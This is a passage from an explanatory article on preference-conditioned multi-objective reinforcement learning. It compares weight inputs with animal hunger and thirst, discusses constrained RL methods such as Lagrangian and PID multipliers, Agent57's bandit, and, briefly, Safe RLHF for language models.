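Designers of humanoid robots use policies like this to let a user adjust a robot's behaviour without retraining it. In *PCHC* (2026), the user's weights apply to only some of the rewards, and the rewards for essential parts of the task always count. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) trains a single humanoid policy that a user can steer by changing the weights at test time.

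The network may learn to behave in much the same way whatever the weights are. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding a training term that rewards distinct behaviour for different weights and by keeping the learning signals for the goals separate until late in the calculation. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes how training itself can narrow the range of weights. Hindsight relabelling treats an episode as if its weights had matched the return the agent achieved. If the agent had equal weights but gathered mostly food, the episode becomes an example for a high weight on food. After many episodes, the critic has trained mainly on weights that fit what the agent already does.

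Kubo and colleagues also train one network for all weights, and each update keeps the new policy close to the previous one. They show that, for the exact version of their algorithm, the policy varies continuously with the weights after any finite number of updates.

### Does the agent do what its weights ask for?

The usual scores don't show whether a network follows its weights. A faulty network might go to the pond when only food counts and to the bush when only water counts. It would produce the return vectors (0, 10) and (10, 0), as a working network would, so its hypervolume and sparsity would be the same. Its expected utility would also be the same if, as is common, the calculation uses the best vector in the network's set for each weighting, regardless of which weights produced that vector.

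de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, demonstrated the problem with three video games. They compared MOPPO with two agents that had no access to the weights, one of them trained by ordinary PPO on a single reward. For each game they trained 30 agents of each type, selected the best runs and tested MOPPO with 30 evenly spaced weightings. In MOBA, a battle-arena game, the ordinary PPO agent had a hypervolume of 1.33 and MOPPO only 0.37. The PPO agent also had a higher expected utility, though it couldn't respond to the weights at all.

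They suggest measuring a rank correlation for each goal. It is 1 if the return on a goal always rises with the weight on that goal, 0 if there is no such tendency, and −1 if the return always falls. The results for MOPPO were mixed:

| Game | Highest correlation | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | combos, 0.87 | dropping pieces, 0.73 | rotating pieces, 0.70 |
| MOBA | experience points, 0.74 | deaths, 0.52 | towers, 0.06 |
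| Snake | deaths, 0.96 | food, −0.16 | corpses, −0.66 |

The Tetris agent's behavior roughly matched the weights. But in Snake, the return from the corpse reward was lower when its weight was higher, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward was badly designed.

But a low correlation doesn't prove that training failed. With three or more goals, even a perfect agent can have a correlation below 1. Suppose one place offers 5 units of food and 10 of warmth, and another offers 10 of water. If the weights are 0.4 on food, 0.6 on water and 0 on warmth, the agent should go for the water, and it gets no food. If the weights are 0.3 on food, 0 on water and 0.7 on warmth, it should go to the warm place, where it gets 5 units of food. Both choices are correct, even though the agent gets less food when the weight on food is higher.

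These tests are only a mild check of how well an agent handles unseen weights. Training draws weights at random from a continuous range, so the agent has probably never trained on the exact test weights, but it has trained on others very close to them. The FP2 experiment was a stricter test of this because it left gaps in the range of training weights.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights in the middle of a game. For 500 steps of Tetris, combos and quick drops had equal weight and rotation had none. For the next 500, only rotation counted. After a short lag, which the researchers attribute to the network's memory, the agent began to rotate pieces much more often. This was a single illustrative game, but it shows that a network can change its behaviour partway through an episode without retraining.

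### Planning as if the weights will last

The Tetris agent gets its reward as soon as it rotates a piece, so it could react after the weights had changed. An agent whose rewards come later has to act before the change, and these methods don't prepare it to do so.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to 10 units of food and the right path to 10 units of water. Both are two moves away, and the agent can't turn back. At the fork only food counts, so the weights on food and water are (1, 0). By the time the agent reaches either one, only water will count, so the weights will be (0, 1).

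With a discount factor of 0.9, a fully trained conditioned network has these values at the fork:

| Path | Q-vector | Score with the weights at the fork | What the agent earns on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (9, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Right | (0, 9) | 0 | 10 |

The agent goes left and earns nothing. Its Q-vectors are accurate, since the left path does lead to food, but it wrongly values that future food at food's current weight.

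The mistake comes from the update rule. The target $\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}}$ uses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ from state $s$ to choose actions in the next state $s'$ and the states after it, so the network learns what will happen if the present weights last forever. Even if the agent took the left path a thousand times and found food worthless at the end each time, it would still go left, because its replay buffer doesn't record the weights on arrival.

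Envelope Q-learning also assumes that the current weights will last. It considers value vectors learned under other weights, but scores them all with the current ones. MOPPO multiplies all the rewards that follow an action by the weights in force when the agent acted. A Pareto-conditioned network takes a target return instead of weights, so the user has to foresee the change and ask for water.

The assumption does little harm if the weights change rarely compared with the length of an episode. For example, in Minecart's sudden pattern, prices stay the same for 50,000 steps, so most trips begin and end under the same prices. The assumption matters more when the agent has to prepare for a change, and it can be harmful even when nobody could predict what the change will be.

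For example, suppose the fork also has a middle path, just as long, that leads to a clearing with 8 units of food and 8 of water, where the agent can take one or the other. When the agent arrives, either only food or only water will count, with equal probability. The left path then earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. The middle path always earns 8, because the agent can choose after it learns which one counts. But if only food counts at the fork, an agent that expects its weights to last will choose the 10 units of food on the left over the 8 in the middle, because it sees no benefit in being able to take water instead.

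The natural remedy is to treat the weights as part of the state, and to let the agent learn how they change. If $\mathbf{w}'$ stands for the weights in force when the next reward arrives, the value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,\mathbf{w},a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\mathbf{w}',a')\,\big]$$

At the original fork, the left path now has a value of 0 and the right path a value of 9, so the agent goes right. If the middle path is added and the weights on arrival are uncertain, the middle path has the highest value. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* takes a similar approach, modelling how preferences change and enlarging the state space accordingly.

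This remedy requires that the agent can observe whatever predicts the change, such as the time since the last one, and that the weights change during training as they will in use. An agent that has learned one pattern of change may plan badly under another. If a user adjusts a robot's weights at unpredictable moments, the best available assumption may be that the current weights will last.

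## Do weight inputs play the part of hunger and thirst?

A conditioned network acts on whatever weights it receives, whether they come from a user, a fuel market or a random number generator. In an animal, the weights would come from the body. A thirsty animal would have a high weight on water, and drinking would lower that weight. Each mouthful would then be worth less than the one before, even though the animal had learned nothing new about water.

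The biological side of this analogy predates the networks. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a food cue, such as a smell, motivates a hungry animal more than a full one. The corresponding change in how pleasant the reward itself is is called *alliesthesia*. Food is more pleasant when one is hungry, and even seawater tastes good to someone short of sodium.

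The analogy between weight inputs and needs like hunger and thirst explains sudden changes in value well, but it works less well when two needs compete. Needs also do several things that a weight input doesn't.

### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

A Q-learning agent corrects a value only after receiving a reward that differs from its estimate. If an animal's response to a cue changes before it has tasted the reward in its new bodily state, this kind of learning can't explain the change. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested for such a change using salt, because laboratory rats have normally never been short of it.

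In training, a metal lever slid out of the wall as a sound played, and then water three times as salty as the sea flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

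After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that produce the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more active.

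Later that day the salt water followed the lever again. The rats now seemed to enjoy it, but the lever did not become more attractive. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the lever lost some of its attraction, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution again.

A merged agent would have had to taste the salt again before it changed the low value it gave the lever. The rats behaved like an itemised agent, which could immediately apply a new weight to the salt it expected. Alternatively, they might have remembered that salt followed the lever and re-evaluated the salt, which would be a simple form of planning. The behaviour alone doesn't show which they did.

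### Where need enters the formula

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such changes. *Incentive salience* is the pull that a cue exerts on an animal, as distinct from the pleasure of the reward. In their model, learned values stay in memory unchanged, and a positive factor $\kappa$ for the body's present state modifies the reward at the moment the animal meets the cue. It does so in one of two ways:

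$$\tilde V(s_t) = \kappa\, r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward directly tied to the cue and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the learned value of the next state. When $\kappa$ is 1, both versions give the ordinary learned value. The cue's motivational value increases with $\kappa$. Each appetite has its own $\kappa$, so a shortage of salt mainly affects cues for salt.

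Multiplication suits cases such as food becoming more attractive with hunger, but it can't make a negative value positive. If intense salt has a value of −1.3 and $\kappa$ rises to 5, multiplying gives −6.5, which is worse. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, gives 0.31, so the salt cue becomes attractive.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region that passes on signals about reward. In the first experiment, rats learned that one tone preceded intense salt and another preceded sugar. At first the neurons fired strongly only for the sugar tone. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly for the salt tone, even before the rats had tasted salt again.

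In the second experiment, a first cue was followed by a second cue and then by sugar. The factor $\kappa$ affects only the immediate reward, so raising it should increase the value of the second cue only. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 2 increases the second cue's value from 10 to 20 and leaves the first cue's at 9. The neurons normally responded most to the first cue. Amphetamine, which stimulates the dopamine system, shifted the response towards the second cue, and so did an earlier course of heavy amphetamine doses. Both effects were present from the first trials.

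These results match the direction of the model's predictions, but nobody measured $\kappa$ independently, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effects. The model also doesn't specify how the body sets $\kappa$.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a suggestion about this, in a model that is almost exactly an itemised agent. The animal learns a separate value $V_i$ for each kind of reward, using a separate error for each:

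$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x)$$

It then weights these values by its current needs $m_i$:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

The need $m_i$ could be proportional to the gap between the body's ideal level of something and its actual level. For salt, it would be negative in a rat with too much and positive in a rat with too little. A rat could therefore value salt correctly the first time it ran short. Millidge and colleagues contrast this with an earlier multi-objective model that multiplies each reward by the need during learning. The values learned by that model already reflect earlier needs, so its behaviour changes only after new experience.

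They compared their model with three sets of data:

- **Dopamine neurons in a monkey.** On the standard theory, these neurons signal a single error for all rewards. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed 19 neurons from one monkey that saw cues for juice or banana. In seven of them, the effect of a reward's value depended on which kind it was, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as many. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of errors. This supports separate errors but not weighting by need, which the experiment didn't vary.
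- **Dopamine release in rats.** The rats had eaten their fill of one of two rewards. On the first trial afterwards, the lever for that reward caused less dopamine release than the other lever. The model reproduces the pattern, with needs fitted to the data.
- **The salt levers.** A simulated agent with separate values approached the salt lever as soon as its need changed, while an agent with a single value kept avoiding it.

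The salt simulation assumes that the animal keeps a running estimate of salt from birth, even when it has no use for salt, because otherwise there would be no estimate to reweight. The role of dopamine may also differ between needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, did not affect salt appetite but did affect how much water the animals drank.

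The two models disagree about what happens when a need changes sign. Suppose three cues predict 1, 2 and 3 units of salt, and a rat with enough sodium dislikes them in proportion. Millidge and colleagues would reverse the sign of the weight, while Zhang and colleagues would add the same amount to every value:

| Salt predicted | Value with enough sodium | Short of sodium, sign reversed | Short of sodium, 4 added |
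|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 units | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 units | −3 | 3 | 1 |

Reversing the sign makes the most disgusting cue the most attractive. Zhang and colleagues reject this as unrealistic, because the best item in a group often remains the best when the whole group becomes more or less attractive. They are less obviously right about salt, since a rat short of sodium has reason to seek the strongest source. Robinson and Berridge used only one salt concentration, so their results fit both models.

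The salt experiment was unusually easy for a method that keeps separate values, because the liquid arrived whatever the rat did. A change in need therefore could not make the rat's estimate of future salt wrong. In a task with many steps, new weights can make such estimates wrong by changing what the agent does later. Millidge and colleagues also tested their agent in a small grid with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. The agent adapted quickly when the valuable object changed, but it still needed some retraining.

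### A network that feels its needs grow

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, made the needs an input to the network, as in a weight-conditioned policy. The vector $\boldsymbol\mu$ lists the needs, and the reward that counts is $\tilde r = \boldsymbol\mu \cdot \mathbf{r}$. The network learns Q-values that satisfy

$$Q(s_t, a_t, \boldsymbol\mu_t) = \tilde r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a', \boldsymbol\mu_{t+1})$$

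The right-hand side uses the *next* needs, $\boldsymbol\mu_{t+1}$, as in the remedy for the agent at the fork, so the network learns how the needs will change.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained such agents in a grid with four rooms, which offer water, food, sleep and play. When the agent is in a room, it earns a reward equal to its need for what the room offers, and that need drops to zero. Its other needs grow by 1 at each step, up to a cap. With a high cap, the possible strategies compare as follows:

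| Strategy | Rewards | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0.5 |
| Step back and forth between two rooms | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| Tour all four rooms, three steps in each | 9, 0, 1 in each room | 3.33 |

Forty-one networks trained with different caps found strategies that suited their caps. When the training was repeated with the need inputs set to zero, the rewards still depended on the agent's real needs. Only one of these 41 networks learned the tour, even though it was the best strategy in most cases, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. The agent has to sense its needs as well as have them affect its reward.

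Another network trained with caps from 1 to 10 and received the cap as an extra input. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised the cap to 15, the network switched to a slightly longer tour that it had not used before, with an average reward of 3.36. They compare this with the instant revaluation seen in animals. But the network's change was only a larger amount of a familiar need, whereas the rats had a new need that made something disgusting desirable.

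Millidge and colleagues argue that if an agent treats its needs as part of the state, it may have to taste salt several times while salt-deprived before its behaviour changes. Their model doesn't need this experience because its formula specifies how need affects value. A network has to learn that relationship from examples, and may get it wrong outside the range those examples cover.

Shuvaev and colleagues also compared 149 neurons from the ventral pallidum of three mice with a network trained on the same task as the mice. The mice received water in some blocks of trials and unpleasant puffs of air in others. Of the neurons, 55 were more active when the mice expected water, 19 were more active when they expected air puffs, and 75 had mixed responses. The network developed two similar groups of units with opposite tuning. But its "motivation" input was just +1 in water blocks and −1 in air-puff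 blocks, so the comparison shows little about how a brain represents degrees of thirst.

### Hungry and thirsty at once

An agent whose weights equal its current needs should keep those needs in balance. Suppose it has a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 12, and each mouthful lowers the corresponding need by 1. It drinks twice, then alternates between food and water. A delay before food or drink takes effect would make each turn of eating or drinking longer, but the turns would stay regular.

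In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) deprived 15 mice of both food and water. They ran 22 sessions in which each mouse, its head held still, had two spouts within equal reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. When a certain odour signalled that a reward was available, the mouse's first lick determined whether it got water or food.

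The mice made long runs of the same choice, then suddenly switched. They neither alternated nor satisfied one need completely before turning to the other. The researchers' fit to the run lengths implies an average of about 16 choices per run. When hunger and thirst were roughly equal, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time.

Need still mattered, because thirstier mice were more likely to choose water. But the previous choice predicted the next one better than the two needs did. (Richman and colleagues measured thirst at each moment by how much water the mouse went on to drink before it was satisfied, and hunger in the same way.)

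They also used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. When they switched, they often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

To explain this, Richman and colleagues suggest that needs act on choice indirectly. They compare the brain's current goal to a ball rolling on uneven ground, with one hollow for food and another for water. In outline, the position $\mathbf{x}$ of the ball changes according to

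$$d\mathbf{x} = -a\,\nabla U(\mathbf{x};\ \text{hunger},\ \text{thirst})\,dt + b\,d\mathbf{W}$$

where $U$ is the height of the ground, $d\mathbf{W}$ is random jostling, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each. Thirst deepens the water hollow and drinking makes it shallower. The ball tends to stay where it is, until a run of random pushes carries it over the ridge. Whichever hollow it occupies when a reward becomes available determines the mouse's choice.

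Simulations with three fitted parameters reproduced the long runs, the influence of need and the uncertain effect of the light. The model also predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch if it has to wait longer between choices, even if its needs stay the same, and the data showed this tendency. In recordings from seven mice, about a fifth of the neurons carried information about the next choice in the second before the odour arrived. That activity became less informative just before a switch, as the model predicts if the ball is near the ridge.

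A weighted sum can't produce this behaviour on its own. Even if each choice were partly random, it would still be independent of the last, so long runs would be rare when needs are balanced. The agent also needs a memory of its current goal. A designer could add the goal to the agent's state or use a network with internal memory. The weights would then influence when the agent changes goals, without determining every choice.

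### What a need does besides setting a price

A bodily need changes as a result of what the animal does, whereas the price of ore in Minecart changes regardless of what the cart digs up. Shuvaev and colleagues' agents do control their needs, but their reward rule lets them gain by neglecting a need, while an animal gains nothing by making itself thirsty. An agent that neglects a room for nine steps earns 9 when it returns, and it loses nothing while the need is growing. In a version meant to resemble smoking, one need could rise to 10 and the others only to 1. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards made longer trips away from the "smoking" room, which let the craving build up. To avoid this, a designer could penalise every increase in a need as well as rewarding every reduction.

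Needs also vary in overall strength, but weights that add up to 1 can't express this. An agent that is slightly hungry and slightly thirsty has the same weights as one that is desperate for both, so it makes the same choices. Richman and colleagues' mice stopped responding to the odour once they had eaten and drunk enough. A designer could reproduce this by adding another goal, such as rest, whose importance stays fixed while hunger and thirst rise and fall.

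Hunger affects learning too. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish first met a stimulus either hungry or full. They later preferred the one they had met when hungry, although the alternative was equally palatable. To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues multiply the prediction error by the need, which changes the learning rule to

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\, m_i^2\, \delta_i$$

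Learning speed depends on the square of the need, so an animal with half the need learns a quarter as fast. Rats that dislike salt can still learn about it, because the square of a negative need is positive. But a rat that was indifferent to salt, with a need of zero, would learn nothing about the lever and would have no stored value to use when it later ran short.

Attention is harder to fit into the analogy. The rats in the lever experiment sniffed and chewed the lever, although nothing they did to it had ever brought them salt. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards would have no reason to do this. In their simulation, Millidge and colleagues assumed that approach increases in proportion to value, so their model explains why the lever became valuable but not why the rats chewed it. Zhang and colleagues add that a cue's pull fades almost as soon as the cue disappears, even though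 the need remains. The brain may also signal need and motivation separately. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* matched one group of neurons in mice to a model of need and another to a model of motivation, whereas a weight input has to represent both.

A need also persists when there is nothing to decide. Richman and colleagues used light to activate thirst neurons while the mice waited quietly, with no spouts or odours. On average, brain activity shifted towards the pattern that preceded choices of water, and returned only slowly after the light went off. By contrast, a weight given to a feedforward network, which has no internal memory, has no effect until the network next computes an action.

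A user can set a weight input to any number, and experimenters can do much the same to a mouse's thirst. When Richman and colleagues activated the thirst neurons of mice that had already had enough to drink, the mice often began drinking again. An artificial signal can therefore drive behaviour much as a natural one does. A typed number, however, lacks the usual connection to a body, in which a shortage of water produces thirst and drinking relieves it.

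## Can an agent adjust its own weights as it goes?

A rule can keep adjusting a weight based on what the agent does. For example, it could raise the weight on water after each day the agent drinks too little and lower it after each day the agent drinks enough. Researchers have devised many such rules, mainly so that designers don't have to find good weights by trial and error.

The rules adjust the weights in response to different things, such as a broken limit, a low score or slow learning. Most do so only during training, so the finished agent keeps the trade-off it learned. A few keep adjusting the weights while the finished agent acts, which is closer to how hunger and thirst work.

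### A penalty that follows a limit

Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can without bumping into things more than 25 times per episode. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for every bump, but it's hard to know how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the robot bumps into things too often, and if it is too large, the robot hardly moves.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer state the limit directly. The agent has to maximise one return while keeping another below a limit $d$:

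$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the average return from deliveries and $J_C$ is the average total cost, in this case the number of bumps.

The usual method turns this back into a weighted sum. The agent maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, where the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

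$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{cost} - \text{limit}))$$

If the limit is 25, the step size $\eta$ is 0.02 and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, a cost of 35 is 10 over the limit and raises $\lambda$ to 0.7. If the next batch has a cost of 20, which is 5 under, $\lambda$ falls to 0.6. The maximum with zero keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for bumping into things. If the two weights must add up to 1, the weight on cost is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so it goes from 0.33 to 0.41 and then to 0.375.

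The designer still has to choose a limit, but "at most 25 bumps" is easier to decide on than the number of deliveries one bump is worth.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The rule adds up all past violations, so $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit. It peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and then pushes the cost further down. The agent becomes too cautious, and $\lambda$ slowly falls until the cost exceeds the limit again.

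Engineers call this *integral control*, because the controller responds to the accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the ordinary multiplier update has this form and added the two other terms of a standard industrial controller:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial)$$

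The proportional term uses the present error $\Delta$, the cost minus the limit. The integral term uses $I$, the running total of errors, which cannot fall below zero. The derivative term uses $\partial$, the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. Three constants $K$, one for each term, set the terms' strengths. With only the integral term, the formula works like the original rule.

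The table shows how the proportional term affects a falling cost. The integral part starts at 0.5, with $K_I = 0.02$ and $K_P = 0.03$.

| Measured cost (limit 25) | Multiplier, integral term only | Multiplier with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

With the proportional term, the penalty is severe at first and eases off as the cost approaches the limit. The derivative term can raise the penalty before any violation, for example when the cost jumps from 10 to 20 but is still within the limit.

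Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards that often lie in the way. With the ordinary rule, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most tasks. A larger step size reduced the oscillations but made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high over a wide range of step sizes, and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

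They also trained separate critics for reward and cost, as in an itemised agent. Earlier methods merged the two into one number, whose value changes whenever $\lambda$ does.

In the usual method, the multiplier is part of the training procedure, not the agent. Ideally $\lambda$ settles at a value that keeps the cost at its limit. Training then stops, and the algorithm returns only the policy. That policy never received $\lambda$ as an input, so changing $\lambda$ afterwards would have no effect. If the arena later contained twice as many hazards, the robot might exceed its limit in every episode without becoming any more careful.

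### A task that no fixed multiplier solves

Sometimes there is no useful value for the multiplier to settle at. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show this with a small monitoring task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves between three places, here called the hub, the east region and the west region. From the hub it must enter one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the hub.

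Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But suppose it maximises a weighted sum, with 1 point for each step at the hub, $\lambda_E$ for each step in the east and $\lambda_W$ for each step in the west:

- If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the hub whenever it can and spends half its time there.
- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in that region forever.
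- If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same score.

In the first two cases, the agent generally breaks a requirement or wastes time it could spend at the hub. In the third, the correct policy ties for best with policies including never leaving the east, just as the coin toss between bush and pond tied with both extremes.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. Under a weighted sum, at least one deterministic policy is always among the best, but tasks with constraints often need a random policy. In those cases, the right policy has to tie with a deterministic one that doesn't solve the task.

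Ordinary multiplier training doesn't find the solution either. In a run of 400,000 rounds, the multipliers kept rising and falling, and the policy kept switching between staying in a region and leaving it immediately. The agent met the requirements on average over the whole run, but stopping the training at any point would have left a policy that didn't meet them.

This seems to conflict with earlier proofs, cited by Stooke and colleagues, that multiplier methods converge to the best policy that respects the constraints, but those proofs rely on further assumptions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues agree that the policy converges if only one policy is best under the final multipliers.

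### Multipliers that keep changing while the agent acts

Since the switching meets the requirements on average, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues build it into the finished agent. Their method has two phases:

1. In training, the algorithm samples many different multipliers and trains one policy that takes them as inputs, like a weight-conditioned network. The policy learns what to do for each setting. No rule updates the multipliers yet.
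2. In use, the network's parameters stay fixed. The multipliers start at zero, the agent acts for a block of $T_0$ steps, and then each multiplier changes according to how the block went:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,\big(c_i - \text{share of the block spent in region } i\big)\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the required share, one third for each region. With a step size of 0.5, a region's multiplier rises by about 0.17 after a block without a visit and falls by 0.33 after a block spent entirely there. The table shows six blocks for a perfectly trained agent, leaving out the occasional step spent crossing between regions.

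| Block | East multiplier | West multiplier | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 | alternates between hub and east |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.04 | stays in the west |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.71 | stays in the east |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.88 | alternates between hub and west |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.79 | alternates between hub and east |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.96 | alternates between hub and west |

After block 6 the multipliers are back at 0.96 and 0.88, and the cycle repeats. The agent has spent exactly a third of its time in each place, although it did not follow the right policy in any block.

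Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind. Like a bodily need, it grows while the agent neglects a region and shrinks while the agent attends to it. It can't fall below zero, which limits how much credit the agent can build up by doing more than it has to, much as an animal can't drink a month's water in advance.

The finished agent also switches its behavior immediately, because it has already learned how to respond to any multiplier in its training range. In ordinary multiplier training on this task, the policy changed about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier passed 1, because the agent had to relearn what to do.

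Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent will meet every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its main reward will be close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy can meet all the requirements by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run performance. It also assumes that training has found the best policy for every setting of the multipliers, which a neural network may not achieve. *Saute RL* (2022) similarly questions whether the algorithm's trained policy satisfies the constraints with certainty.

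In a larger test, the agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

But the guarantee covers only long-run averages. In the table, the agent ignores the east throughout blocks 2, 4 and 6. That may be acceptable for a patrol, but an animal with a quota of water could die of thirst during a long block. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related objection that limiting total cost doesn't guarantee safety in each state. In theory, guaranteeing that would take a separate multiplier for every state, and a continuous environment has infinitely many states.

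Like the conditioned network at the fork, the agent acts as if its current multipliers won't change. This does no harm in the monitoring task because the agent can always turn back.

A requirement that becomes impossible to meet is a more serious problem. If someone locked the door to the east region, the multiplier for that region would rise after every block without limit. The agent would spend more and more time trying to get in, and eventually the multiplier would leave the range the agent had trained on.

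### Choosing a mix before each game

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses its weights according to its results. It was the first program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 video games in a widely used Atari collection. Some of these games require hundreds of actions before the first point, so an agent rewarded only for points may never discover how to score.

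The agent therefore receives a second reward for novelty, which is larger in situations unlike those it has met before. Its total reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{score}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on novelty. One system learns 32 policies, each with its own $\beta$ and its own discount factor. Policies with a high $\beta$ explore a lot and look only a short way ahead, while those with a low $\beta$ concentrate on points and look further ahead.

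A *bandit algorithm* chooses among the 32 policies. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and the problem is how to find the machine that pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before each game, it gives every policy a rating, which is its average score in recent games plus a bonus if it has rarely had a turn.
2. It usually picks the policy with the highest rating, and sometimes picks one at random.
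3. The agent plays the whole game with that policy, and the algorithm records the points.

Old games drop out of the average because the agent keeps improving, so a policy that scored badly last week might do well now.

The preferred mix changed during training in some games. In *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider*, for example, the algorithm chose exploratory policies at first and later chose ones that focused on scoring points. In *Skiing*, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, it quickly settled on a discount factor close to 1. An older agent could also beat the human benchmark in *Skiing* with such a discount factor, but using it for every game made learning unstable.

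To measure the effect of the bandit algorithm alone, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added it to an agent without a novelty reward, where it could choose only the discount factor. The number of games on which the agent beat the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54. On ten especially difficult games, the average score, capped at human level, improved by almost 20 percentage points. The gain was smaller for an agent that already had the novelty reward.

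Agent57 is also itemised, with separate networks estimating future points and future novelty. It adds the two estimates, weighting novelty by $\beta$. In one test, the agent had to find a coin in an empty room, and picking up the coin ended the episode. The best policy for points was therefore to take the coin at once, while the best policy for novelty was to avoid it and explore the room. A single network struggled to learn both policies when $\beta$ was large, but separate networks learned them well.

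Agent57's bandit algorithm keeps choosing weights during evaluation, so the agent can change them after a bad game but not in the middle of one. The algorithm also compares mixes of weights only by the points they earn, which makes novelty a means to a higher score rather than a rival goal. Hunger and thirst are separate goals, because an animal that has eaten enough still needs water, whether or not drinking helps it find food.

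### Helpful and harmless language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a similar problem with competing rewards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted scores. But a clear and complete answer to a question about how to commit a crime is both helpful and harmful.

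Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model also learned to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They then trained the language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier that they updated using a running average of the cost.

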